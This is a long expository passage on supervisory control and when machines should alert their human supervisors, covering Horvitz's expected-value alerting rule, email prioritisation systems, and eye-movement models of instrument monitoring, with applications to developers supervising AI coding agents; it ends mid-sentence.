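# When a machine should interrupt its supervisor: models of human attention and attention-sensitive alerting

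## Supervisory control and the shortage of attention

In supervisory control, a person called the supervisor sets goals for machines, watches them and corrects them, while the machines do the moment-to-moment work. A pilot supervises an autopilot, an operator in a control room supervises a power plant, and a programmer may now supervise several AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write, test and repair code without step-by-step instruction. The machines run without help most of the time, but occasionally something comes up that only the supervisor can settle. One person cannot watch everything, so designers give the machines a way to alert the supervisor and then have to decide when the machines should use it.

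Several fields have studied when a machine should interrupt its supervisor, including human factors (the study of how people and equipment work together), human-computer interaction and operations research. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999), a Microsoft Research paper mainly about email, proposed that a computer should alert its user only when the expected benefit of the alert exceeds the expected harm of the interruption. Much of the work on the subject relies on this rule.

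### What supervisors do

The standard definition of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop at the US National Research Council, traces the name to an analogy with management. A boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the boss. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. A control loop is the cycle of measuring something, comparing the measurement with a target and acting on the difference, and a computer closes the loop when no person has to take part in each pass. In a broader sense, the computer only translates.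 It condenses data into a readable display, or expands a short command into many detailed actions, without responding to the results. Supervisory control in the strict sense makes alerting hard because the machine can act on new information with only blanket permission, and things happen between the supervisor's looks.

*Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes Sheridan's 1992 description of operators as "intermittently programming and continually receiving information". Anybody can give instructions now and then, but "continually" is optimistic, because a supervisor with other work to do will not keep looking at the information.

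Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. A pilot chooses a route and an altitude, enters them into the autopilot, watches the instruments, takes the controls if the aircraft strays, and learns from the flight. In their example of a nuclear power plant, electronic safeguards respond automatically to extreme abnormalities, which leave no time for thought. The operator has the less clear-cut work of following up and of handling the less threatening failures entirely.

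*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case with coding agents. A developer opens three sessions, one for a new user interface feature, one for a server bug and one for writing tests, and answers a question from the second while the other two continue.

Sheridan's five steps seem to fit such work only partly. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers each spend up to about 40 minutes on a task of their own with their usual agents, then had each of them draw a diagram of the workflow. The diagrams included a waiting stage, in which developers left an agent running and turned to something else, such as another agent or YouTube. They also separated review, the inspection of finished work, from monitoring, whereas Sheridan had included it in monitoring. When the researchers sorted 1,114 excerpts from developers'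 Reddit discussions by stage, 366 concerned review and only 73 monitoring, though these counts reflect what people write about, not how many hours they spend on each stage. The 19 developers had also heard an explanation of Sheridan's framework before drawing their diagrams, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it fits. Their departures from it, especially the waiting stage, are more credible for the same reason.

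Another, deeper mismatch is that Sheridan's framework dealt with physical systems that have a clear ground truth, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out. An altimeter can settle whether an aircraft is at its intended altitude, but nothing on a developer's screen settles whether the code does what the developer intended. A machine that cannot tell whether anything is wrong is badly placed to decide whether to raise an alert.

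### Why attention runs short

Sheridan and Hennessy argue that supervisors need alerts because complex, semi-autonomous systems produce more events than a person can be aware of at once. Even a supervisor with access to every relevant fact might not be able to take them all in before deciding. They conclude that a good system would supply the information needed for a decision and no more, and would alert the supervisor to conditions that may require attention, such as failures.

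A person can do few demanding things at once, and this is the first limit on supervision. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, who heads a company and has between five and twenty agents at work on a busy day, cites the psychologist Harold Pashler's finding that while the brain selects a response to one task, selection for a second task waits. Danjou admits that he is stretching Pashler's experiments, which concern split-second reactions in a laboratory. His own experience of overload applies more directly. He forgets what an agent was drafting and approves a sales email that he has not properly read. Switching between tasks adds a further difficulty. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues returned to a window and could not remember what instructions the agent in it had received.

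Adding more machines, meanwhile, is easy. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents generating between 33.9 and 46.8 tokens a second (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word), while an adult reads about 5.3. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor reads, and a supervisor rarely has only one. Of the 14 developers they interviewed, eight usually ran three sessions at once. The most each developer had run ranged from three to eight, except for one who described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 complained of the overhead of coordinating and monitoring. The researchers had recruited these enthusiasts inside their own organisation for their experience with parallel sessions, so most programmers probably manage fewer.

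The same thing happens to whole organisations. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) cites an engineering account by the AI company Anthropic, which reports that the number of changes merged into the company's code each day rose from roughly 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Lee sells a product for companies with this problem, and so has an interest in making it look large. Still, no company can hire enough reviewers to match a twelvefold increase in four months.

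Amdahl's law, a result from parallel computing, puts a ceiling on what more machines can achieve. Suppose a share *s* of a job has to pass through one person and the rest divides evenly among *N* agents. The job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If the person's share of the work is one fifth, eight agents make the work about 3.3 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than five times as fast. According to Dr. Web's *Parallele KI-Agenten*, the Google engineer Addy Osmani applies this rule, Amdahl's law, to coding agents and advises developers to run only as many as they can check properly. He puts that number in the low single digits for most people, which agrees with the three sessions in the interviews.

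The law treats *s* as fixed, but a designer can try to reduce it. The human share consists partly of judgement and partly of finding out which machine needs help. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows the state of every session and flags the ones that need input, along with tools for planning and recording the work. When 16 developers worked on matched tasks with and without it, they finished 63% more tickets per unit of time with the tool and supervised on average one more agent at peak. They did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. The tasks were short, the sample was small, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the flags from that of the other tools. Still, it is plausible that better signalling reduces the time people spend searching and does much less to reduce the time they need to judge.

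Herbert Simon, who taught computer science and psychology at Carnegie-Mellon University, argued in his 1971 talk *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information must create a scarcity of attention. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, quote his conclusion that this creates "a need to allocate that attention efficiently" among all the sources that compete for it. Simon also held that information demands more of the recipient than of the sender, a point Hapgood picks out in the notes on the talk in *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018). Since a machine can send an alert with almost no effort, nothing limits the number of alerts unless the designer counts the recipient's time against the sender.

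Horvitz and colleagues applied this view of attention to computer use, calling it "the most valuable and scarcest commodity in human-computer interaction". They argued that computing power and network bandwidth had grown rapidly for two decades while the limits of human information processing had stayed constant. They assumed that attention was scarce and did not set out to measure it. The assumption does not hold for every supervisor at all times. An operator on a quiet night shift has attention to spare but may struggle to keep it on a panel where nothing happens. For someone supervising three agents on a deadline, the assumption holds well enough.

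### Alerts, misses and false alarms

An alert is any signal that a machine sends to draw a person's attention, whether or not it asks for an answer. The beep of a washing machine at the end of its cycle is an alert. An interruption is a break in what a person was doing, as when the telephone rings while someone is adding up a column of figures. An alert does not always cause an interruption. The beep does not interrupt someone sitting idle next to the machine, but it may be disruptive ten minutes later, when that person is busy.

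An alerting system can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real problem that raises no alert, such as a fire in a house where the smoke detector has a flat battery. A false alarm is an alert when there is no problem, such as when burnt toast sets off the detector. How often each occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs among all the cases examined. If two of the 400 emails that reach someone in a week need an answer the same day, the base rate of urgent email is 0.5%. When real problems are that rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones, because almost all the cases it examines are harmless.

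### Interrupting too much and too little

An alerting policy, the rule that determines when a machine sends an alert, can interrupt too much or too little. These errors overlap with false alarms and misses but are not the same. A printer's warning that it will need toner next month may be true, but in the middle of a presentation it is still an unnecessary interruption. Silence about a real problem can be the right choice if the person is going to look within a minute anyway and nothing gets worse in the meantime. A good policy therefore has to account for how much harm a delay would do and what the person is doing, as well as whether a problem exists.

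The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews suffered mostly from too little alerting. They sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting on an unanswered question. Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, but developers overlooked them most consistently. Strictly speaking, these were not misses, since the question was on the screen, but often the only sign of it was a spinner that had stopped turning or a dot that had stopped blinking in another window. An agent that goes ahead on a wrong guess can do more harm than one that waits, which only wastes time.

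*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the opposite error. Users of AI agents approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a tendency called approval fatigue. This is a position paper that draws on other people's evidence. If its argument is right, a designer who worries about interrupting too little cannot simply have the machine ask whenever there is doubt, because a supervisor who has learned to click through every request will also click through the one that matters.

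### Two research traditions

Engineering psychology, which studies how people work with instruments and machines, was the first field to take up the problem. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) divides its history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases, in which researchers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the whole control loop with the human operator as one component, and then turned to computers that help the operator decide. Models of how operators watch instruments have been part of this work since the 1950s. They treat the operator as someone with one pair of eyes and many dials, and are used to calculate how often each dial needs checking. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what Mitchell and colleagues recount as an irony of automation: the more a system can do by itself, the more the operator's skills and grasp of the situation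 decay, so that the person is least prepared to step in when it matters most. In a short essay, *Automation*, Sheridan compares modelling a person's relation to automation with modelling "management", and sees no sense in expecting a single model of either.

Computing researchers took up the problem in the 1990s, when personal computers ran many programs at once, each with its own notices to show. They asked whether a given message should be shown now. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* describes two systems from Microsoft Research. Priorities, which went into use inside the company in 1998, learned from how people handled their email to estimate the cost of a delay in reading each new message, and sent the most urgent ones to the user's cell phone. The experimental Notification Platform also inferred what the user was doing from signals such as desktop activity, the position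 of the face and the sound of conversation. It put a dollar value on each incoming item and weighed that value against the cost of interrupting.

Models of instrument-watching and attention-sensitive alerting both try to estimate how long a person would take to look without being prompted. The longer that time, the more an alert is worth. Horvitz and colleagues need the estimate for their alerting rule and infer it from the user's habits and current activity. Models of instrument-watching try to predict it for an operator in front of a panel.

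### The order of the designer's decisions

The designer of an alerting policy starts with a rule that compares the benefit of an alert with the harm of interrupting. Applying it requires estimates of how soon the supervisor would notice the problem unaided and how much harm an interruption would do at that moment. The designer can then choose when the alert should arrive, what form it should take, and whether an imperfect detector's threshold should allow more false alarms to reduce misses, or the reverse. If one person supervises several machines, the designer also has to work out how many that person can handle and which should come first. With AI agents, the designer must decide when an agent should stop to ask what its user meant and which actions need permission, questions that hardly arise with an autopilot. Finally, the designer tests the policy with people doing realistic tasks, because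 every earlier step depends on guesses about how people will behave.

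## The alerting rule: weighing the value of an alert against the cost of interruption

To compare the benefit of an alert with the harm of an interruption, a designer needs to express both as numbers in the same unit. Horvitz and colleagues took their method from decision theory, which ranks choices by adding up the value of every possible outcome, each weighted by its probability. They applied it to email, so the example here is also about email, with invented numbers. A message arrives while a person is at their desk, and the computer can either announce it or leave it until the person next opens the inbox. All losses are in points. A point could stand for a dollar or a minute of lost work, as long as it stands for the same thing throughout.

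### What an alert costs

An alert costs more when the person is concentrating than when they are idle, and the computer can only guess which. Horvitz and colleagues therefore list the possible states of attention, from focused writing to casual conversation and travel, so that the person is always in exactly one of them. The expected cost of alerting is then

ECA = Σⱼ Cᵃ(Aᵢ, Fⱼ) · p(Fⱼ | Eᵃ).

Aᵢ is a kind of alert, such as a chime or a box on the screen, and Fⱼ is one of the states of attention. Cᵃ(Aᵢ, Fⱼ) is the cost of giving that alert to a person in that state, which combines the distraction with the nuisance of a box covering what the person was looking at. Eᵃ is the evidence about the person's attention, such as the calendar, recent typing or the sound of a conversation in the room, and p(Fⱼ | Eᵃ) is the probability of the state given that evidence. The computer multiplies cost by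 probability for each state, of which there are only three in the example, and adds up the results (Σⱼ).

| State of attention | Probability | Cost of an alert | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused work | 0.6 | 8 | 4.80 |
| Light work | 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Idle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 5.75 |

The ECA is 5.75, a weighted average that doesn't match the cost of any single state. Focused work contributes 4.8 of it, so the ECA depends mostly on how sure the computer is that the person is concentrating and how bad it is to break that concentration. Estimating these probabilities and costs is a separate problem.

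### What a delay costs

The benefit of an alert is that the person learns something sooner. To measure it, Horvitz and colleagues start from the expected cost of delayed action, a quantity that earlier work had applied in emergency medicine and aerospace:

ECDA = max Σⱼ u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t₀) · p(Hⱼ | E) − max Σⱼ u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t) · p(Hⱼ | E).

In this formula Aᵢ is something the person might do about the situation, no longer an alert. Hⱼ is a possible state of the world, E is the evidence about it, and u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t) is the value of taking action Aᵢ at time t if Hⱼ is true. Each "max" picks the action with the largest sum, so the first half is the value of the best action now, at time t₀, and the second half is the value of the best action later, at time t.

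Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with chest pain has a blocked artery with probability 0.3 and indigestion with probability 0.7. Immediate treatment for a blocked artery is worth 100 if the artery is blocked and 80 if it is not, because the treatment has side effects. Sending the patient home is worth 0 if the artery is blocked and 90 if it is not. Immediate treatment has an expected value of 86 and sending the patient home 63, so the doctor should treat. If an hour's delay cuts the value of treating a real blockage from 100 to 60, treatment is still the better choice, but its expected value falls to 74, a reduction of 12.

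The formula fits email less well than medicine. It picks one action for all the possible states because a doctor often has to act without knowing the diagnosis, but someone who has read a message usually knows what it is about and can choose an action to suit. A larger difficulty is that the computer would need information on every action a message might call for and how the value of each changes from minute to minute.

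Horvitz and colleagues avoid this by sorting messages into a few criticality classes and giving each class a constant rate of loss. For a message that arrives at t₀ and that the person reads at t, the expected cost of delayed review is

ECDR = (t − t₀) · Σᵢ Cᵈ(Hᵢ) · p(Hᵢ | Eᵈ).

Hᵢ now means that the message belongs to class i, Cᵈ(Hᵢ) is the loss per minute for that class, and p(Hᵢ | Eᵈ) is the probability of that class given evidence Eᵈ from the message itself. The sum on the right is the message's expected criticality, EC, which is the expected loss for each minute the message goes unread.

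In the example, an urgent message loses 0.5 points a minute and a routine one 0.02. If the new message is urgent with probability 0.2, its expected criticality is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116 points a minute. Although the message is probably routine, 0.1 of the 0.116 comes from the chance that it is urgent.

### From the two costs to a decision

The loss stops when the person reads the message, and people read their email without prompting. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between two such looks the inspection interval, I. If the person last looked at time L, the expected loss without any alert is

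ECDR′ = EC · Σⱼ p(Iⱼ) · (L + Iⱼ − t₀),

where Iⱼ is a possible length of the interval and p(Iⱼ) its probability. The bracket is the time from the arrival of the message to the next look. The probabilities have to take account of the time that has already passed. Suppose the person's intervals are 10 or 50 minutes, equally often, and the last look was 20 minutes before the message arrived. The 10-minute interval is no longer possible, so the person will look in 30 minutes. A computer that went on giving each interval a probability of one half would count a delay of minus 10 minutes and arrive at an average of only 10.

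An alert at time t cannot recover what the delay has already cost. The expected value of transmitting an alert is therefore the loss without an alert minus the loss up to now:

EVTA = ECDR′ − EC · (t − t₀).

The arrival time cancels out, and what remains is the expected criticality multiplied by the expected number of minutes until the person would look anyway. In the example the person would look in 30 minutes, so an alert now is worth 0.116 × 30 = 3.48 points. The last step subtracts the cost of the interruption from this value:

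NEVA = EVTA − ECA.

The rule is to alert when the net expected value of the alert, NEVA, is positive. Here it is 3.48 − 5.75 = −2.27, so the computer should wait. If the probability that the message is urgent were 0.4, the expected criticality would be 0.212 points a minute, the alert would be worth 6.36, and the NEVA would be 0.61, so the computer should alert. The computer should interrupt whenever the probability exceeds about 0.36, even if the message is more likely to be routine than urgent.

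A longer delay or a lower interruption cost can also justify an alert. At a probability of 0.2, an alert would break even when the person would otherwise not look for about 50 minutes. It would also be worthwhile if the computer knew that the person was idle or doing light work, since the cost of interrupting either state is below 3.48. A computer that always knew the person's state could alert in those two states and stay silent in the third, gaining an average of 0.44 points per message over always waiting. That gain is the most that better sensors could be worth per message, at least for messages like this one.

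NEVA compares an alert now with no alert at all, so a positive value does not prove that now is the best moment. For the message with a probability of 0.4, suppose the person will certainly be idle in five minutes. An alert then would still be worth 5.3 points and would cost only 0.5, for a net gain of 4.8 instead of 0.61. Horvitz and colleagues also allow a different baseline, in which the system holds the message until an interruption costs almost nothing. The relevant delay is then the time until the person is free. An alert now saves only five minutes of loss, or 1.06 points, which is less than the cost of interrupting, so the rule correctly favors waiting.

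The formula also assumes that the person reads the message the moment the chime sounds. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) logged the computer use of 20 Microsoft employees. Sixteen switched to Outlook, the company's email program, within a minute after 26% of notifications on average, and the other four never did. These numbers understate the effect of the notifications, because each one showed the sender and subject, which was often enough for someone to decide that the message could wait. The Notification Platform dealt with the problem explicitly. As *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* describes it, the system considered every device and form of alert, allowed for the information that a small display would lose and the chance that the person would not notice, subtracted the cost of the disruption and chose the option with the highest net value.

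### Bundling messages

One alert can announce several messages, and the person then pays for one interruption, though a slightly more complicated one. For n messages M₁ to Mₙ, the sum becomes

NEVA = Σᵢ EVTA(Mᵢ, t) − ECA(n),

where EVTA(Mᵢ, t) is the value of announcing message Mᵢ at time t and ECA(n) is the expected cost of an alert about n messages. Suppose two messages arrive together, each urgent with probability 0.2, and an alert about both costs 6.5. Neither justifies an alert alone. Together they are worth 6.96, so the NEVA is 0.46 and the computer should announce them. The second message adds only 0.75 to the cost and 3.48 to the value. Once an alert is going out anyway, it should include any message that is worth more than the little it adds to the complexity.

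Waiting for more messages does not always make an alert worthwhile, because the time it saves shrinks as the person's next look approaches. If the second message arrives 15 minutes after the first and the next look is still due at the original time, an alert saves only 15 minutes on each message. Alerting the person to both is then worth 3.48, well below the cost of interrupting. With these numbers, the second message has to arrive within about two minutes of the first for a bundled alert to be worthwhile. Bundling helps most when messages arrive fast compared with how often the person looks.

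### The Priorities system

To apply the rule to email, a computer has to estimate the criticality of new messages. Horvitz and colleagues built the Priorities prototypes to do this. A person sorts sample messages into classes by hand, and the program selects the words and other features that best separate the classes. These include the sender's place in the organisation, the number of recipients, phrases such as "as soon as possible", future dates and direct requests for help. The program then trains a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of examples, and converts a new message's position relative to that boundary into a probability. Two classes, time-critical and everything else, were enough for useful estimates of expected criticality.

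Horvitz and colleagues trained one classifier on about 1,500 messages, roughly half of them high priority, and tested it on 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages that a user had picked from a large inbox. Hand-picked messages are probably easier to classify than ordinary mail, since people tend to pick clear cases. Few inboxes are also half urgent, as this test set was. In a second test, one of the three researchers rated the criticality of 200 messages from 1 to 100, using mail received over three days. These ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the expected criticality that the program computed.

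This high correlation is weak evidence that the alerting rule works. The ratings came from one person, who had helped build the system. Correlation also ignores scale. If the program doubled all its loss rates, the correlation would stay at 0.9, but the first message in the example would be worth 6.96 instead of 3.48, and the computer would interrupt instead of waiting. The rule needs loss rates that are correct relative to the cost of interruption, and neither test checked this. Horvitz and colleagues also did not measure whether people worked better or missed less with the system. The version they distributed inside Microsoft ranked and forwarded mail by criticality. Priorities-Attend, the version that made decisions using NEVA, was a testbed with a hand-built model of attention.

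Google later worked on a similar problem with far more data. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes a feature that ranks mail by the probability that the user will act on it within a certain time. On 160,000 messages that users had marked as important or unimportant, a single model for everybody was wrong 45% of the time. Adding a model for each user reduced the errors to 38%, and adding a personal threshold reduced them to 31%. These numbers are pessimistic, because people mostly mark a message when the program has got it wrong, but the differences between them still show how poorly one person's idea of importance carries over to another. Among Google employees with similar volumes of mail, about 2,000 users of the feature spent 6% less time reading mail than people without it, though other differences between the groups could explain part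 of that. Priority Inbox sorts mail and does not decide when to interrupt, so this result supports only the half of the rule that concerns the value of an alert.

In February 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced Outlook Mobile Manager, a product that sent selected email to mobile devices. Knies, in *OMM*, calls it a descendant of Priorities. It came with a general urgency classifier that adapted to its user after a few hundred training messages, and it forecast when the user would return to the computer, which is an estimate of the inspection interval. To control interruptions, the user had separate settings for work, home and vacation, and could limit the number of messages per day. A simulator estimated how many alerts the settings would produce. The product thus kept the estimates of urgency and delay but, as Knies describes it, had no running estimate of the cost of an interruption.

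Microsoft Research's page on *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* also calls Priorities an ancestor of Focused Inbox, which now splits Outlook mail into important and other messages. The connection is loose. According to Petri's *How the Focused Inbox Replaces Clutter Inside Office 365*, the name and design came from Acompli, a company Microsoft bought in late 2014, while the learning came largely from Clutter, an earlier Outlook feature. Clutter did come from Microsoft Research, but TechRadar's *How Microsoft's Clutter can tame your email inbox and save you time* reports that it emerged from four years of work with the email team in which the researchers' other ideas went nowhere. Outlook's more recent Prioritize My Inbox lets people type instructions such as "emails from my manager", and Microsoft says more than 2,000 customer organisations have received it. All these features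 sort messages by importance, but none of the descriptions mentions weighing a message against what the person is doing at that moment, which was the new part of the 1999 proposal.

### What the rule assumes

NEVA makes sense only if the loss from a delay and the harm of an interruption can be measured on the same scale. It is not obvious that they can, especially when an employee is interrupted to prevent a loss to the employer. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each situation. They report that people were comfortable with the question, which analysts of medical decisions also use, but this is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, since nobody had to pay. Aberdeen and colleagues found that Gmail users disagreed about the relative cost of the two kinds of error, and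 that their behaviour did not reveal how much important mail they wanted to see, so users had to adjust the threshold themselves.

A better defence of the common scale is that it is unavoidable. Any policy that alerts for some messages and not for others implies a cost of interruption, whether or not the designer writes it down. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) still use a common scale in *Value of Information*, where language-model agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead gives the agent a fixed budget of the user's attention for a whole task. The designer need not set a cost in advance, but the budget implies one, which is the value of the best question that no longer fits. Moderate errors in the cost also do little harm on a single message. In the example, the cost of an alert would have to fall by about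 40% before waiting became the wrong answer for the first message. For the message with a probability of 0.4, an 11% rise in the cost would change the decision, but the wrong decision would then lose less than a point. Errors in the same direction on every message are more dangerous, because the small losses add up.

A constant loss rate is a reasonable approximation when the computer does not know the deadline. Suppose that an urgent message has a 1% chance each minute of becoming too late to act on, with a loss of 50 points if it does. The expected loss is 0.5 points in the first minute and about 13 over half an hour, compared with 15 at a constant rate. Real losses need not grow evenly, as Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a message about a meeting, where further delay matters much less once the meeting has passed. A 30-minute delay may do no harm if the meeting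 starts in two hours, but may make the message useless if it starts in 20 minutes. When the computer knows the deadline, the designer should use it in the full formula for delayed action.

The assumption fits some machines better than it fits email. A coding agent that has stopped to wait for an answer loses working time at a steady rate until the answer comes. The assumption does not fit an agent that continues on a wrong guess, since each step builds on the mistake and the work needed to correct it probably grows at an increasing rate.

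Adding up the values of bundled messages assumes that the value of each message doesn't depend on the others. Horvitz and colleagues point out that this can overstate the value of a bundle, because messages that arrive in a row are often about the same thing. In the example, if as little as a seventh of the second message repeated the first, the alert would no longer be worth the interruption. The sum can also understate the value, as when one message contains an address and the next contains the door code, and neither is much use alone. Overstatement is the more common error, and a program can easily reduce it by treating a whole email conversation as one message. Machines that share a component are a harder case, because a single fault can produce an alert from each of them and the sum would count the same problem many times.

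The last assumption is that people keep looking at the same rate whatever the alerting policy. Iqbal and Horvitz tested something close to this by having their 20 participants turn off email notifications for the second of two weeks. On average, participants opened Outlook 21.9 times an hour with notifications and 19.3 times without, not a significant difference. Twelve people opened it less often without notifications and eight more often, and Iqbal and Horvitz found the change significant within each group. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because sorting people by whether a number went up or down produces a rise in one group and a fall in the other even if the changes are random. Thirteen of the 18 people who answered a survey afterwards felt that their habits had changed, but again in both directions.

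The best evidence that checking habits are stable comes from a randomised trial. Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) had people turn off their phone notifications for a week and compared them with a control group, with 205 participants in all. The logs showed no effect on how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. But a week may be too short for habits to change, and turning off all alerts is different from introducing selective ones. People who trust a machine to alert them when something matters have a reason to stop checking.

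Someone who relies on selective alerts can't tell from silence alone whether nothing is urgent or the system has failed. In an anecdote reported by Knies, Horvitz was visiting Stanford when he noticed that he had received no messages from Priorities. He wondered whether nothing had been urgent enough, then called home and learned that a windstorm had cut the power to the server.

Reliance on alerts also changes the calculation. If the person in the example starts to trust the alerts and looks less often, so that the next look is 50 minutes away instead of 30, the value of alerting them to the first message rises to 5.80. This is now above the interruption cost of 5.75, so the message justifies an alert when it did not before. More messages then justify alerts, which gives the person even less reason to look. A designer can account for this by measuring the inspection interval again after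 people have used the system for a while and using the new interval in the formula. However, the formula has no term for the risk that the alerts will fail after the person has stopped looking.

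## What a supervisor notices without an alert

The value of an alert depends on how long the person would otherwise take to look. For email, a log of when someone opens the inbox gives a fair estimate of that time. The designer of a new control panel has no such log, so they need a model that predicts where people will look and how often.

The average wait before a problem is noticed depends on how much the intervals between looks vary, as well as on their average length. If a person looks exactly every 30 minutes, a problem that arises at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average. If the intervals are 10 and 50 minutes, equally often, the average interval is still 30 minutes but the average wait is nearly 22, because a problem is five times as likely to arise in a long interval as in a short one. A designer who estimates the wait as half the average interval will undervalue alerts for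 anyone who looks irregularly.

### How often a changing display needs a look

John Senders proposed one of the earliest models in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller* (1964). He argued that an operator has to read instruments in turn because the eyes can fix on only one place at a time. How often each instrument needs a reading depends on its bandwidth, the highest frequency in its pointer's movement. By a theorem from communications engineering, reconstructing a signal from separate readings requires at least two readings per cycle of its fastest component. An instrument with a bandwidth of *W* cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) therefore needs at least 2*W* looks per second. If the fastest cycle takes ten seconds, *W* is 0.1 Hz and the operator should look at least every five seconds.

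To test this, Senders had five undergraduates watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. The bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, give the line that best fitted the results:

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44*W*,

with a correlation of 0.98. The students looked at every dial a little more often than the theorem requires, and very nearly in proportion to its bandwidth.

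The result held less well with six dials. Five high-school students watched dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, and their looks per second at a dial of bandwidth *W* followed a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61*W*. They looked at the slowest dial about every 5 seconds, when every 17 would have been enough, and at the fastest about every 2 seconds, when they needed to look every second. Senders suspected that they kept forgetting the readings of the slow dials. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) estimates that a look takes about 0.4 seconds, including the movement of the eyes, so an operator can manage 2.5 looks a second and a total bandwidth of about 1.25 Hz. Overload alone is a poor explanation for the students' results, because both panels had a total bandwidth of 1.20 Hz, just under that limit.

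Senders and colleagues also conceded that the first experiment had not really tested the theorem. The students only had to catch the signals crossing a limit, not reconstruct them. They looked at each pointer in proportion to its bandwidth because every pointer had the same range of movement and the same limit. A pointer with a tighter limit would have needed more looks at the same bandwidth.

An observer watching for a limit should also use the last reading. In the same report, Jerome Elkind derived a rule for when to look again, which is the first time τ at which

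ρ(τ) · Y + n · σ · √(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L.

Y is the last reading, measured from the signal's average, σ is the signal's standard deviation (its typical distance from the average), and L is the limit. ρ(τ) is the correlation between two readings taken τ apart, and n sets the risk the observer will accept. The first term is the best guess at the new value, and the second is a margin that grows as the last reading ages. Suppose the water level in a tank has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the limit is 20 cm above the average, and the correlation decays exponentially, falling to 0.37 after a minute. The operator accepts a 1% chance that the level will be over the limit at the next look, so n is about 2.33. After a reading at the average, the operator can wait 40 seconds before looking again. After a reading 10 cm above the average, the wait drops to 8 seconds, and after one 15 cm above, to less than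 2 seconds.

The cameras of the 1960s could not record eyes and pointers together, so Senders could not check whether people behave this way. Eisma and colleagues tested this with 86 students, who watched six dials in seven 90-second videos. The line relating looks to bandwidth was almost the same as with Senders's six dials, but the students did not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look when it moved fast. They had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, whereas Senders had given his subjects at least ten hours of practice because he thought people had to learn the bandwidths first.

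The likely explanation is that people see pointers move out of the corner of the eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, repeated the task with 33 students and, in half the trials, blanked out everything except the area around where the student was looking. Blanking reduced the slope of the line from 0.47 to 0.095 and the share of crossings that the students reported in time from 46.8% to 31.1%. Much of what had looked like knowledge of the signals was therefore a response to movement. The researchers acknowledge that hours of practice might have built up more knowledge. But a model fitted to dials probably overestimates how soon a new user will check an AI agent in a hidden window, where no movement can catch the eye.

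Even with all six dials in view, the students reported fewer than half of the crossings within half a second, so someone who is looking at a panel can still need an alert.

### Risk, effort and value

Senders's first model leaves out the cost of missing something. In 1966 his colleague Jaime Carbonell proposed treating the instruments as a queue for the pilot's attention. An instrument's risk is the probability that it has crossed its limit since the last look, multiplied by the cost of missing the crossing. The pilot looks at the instrument with the highest risk. This resets that instrument's risk to zero while the others keep growing.

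Suppose a pilot looks at one instrument a second, and the risk grows by 0.2 points a second on the altimeter and 0.05 on the fuel gauge. The pilot looks at the altimeter for the first four seconds. By the fifth, the risk is 0.25 on the fuel gauge and 0.2 on the altimeter, which was checked a second earlier, so the pilot looks at the fuel gauge. An instrument that seldom changes can still get regular looks if missing a change would be serious enough.

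*Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) tested the model on three pilots in a flight simulator, comparing the simulated share of looks at each instrument with the pilots' recorded eye movements. The two correlated well, but the sample was small, and Eisma and colleagues note that the model has received little attention since. In the model, the risk of not checking an instrument grows over time, as the expected loss from an unread message does in the alerting rule. A pilot who followed the model perfectly would already look where the known risk was greatest, so an alert would help only when the machine had detected something the pilot had no reason to expect.

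Real people are also lazy and distractible. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues allowed for this in the SEEV model, named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. The tendency to look at a display A is

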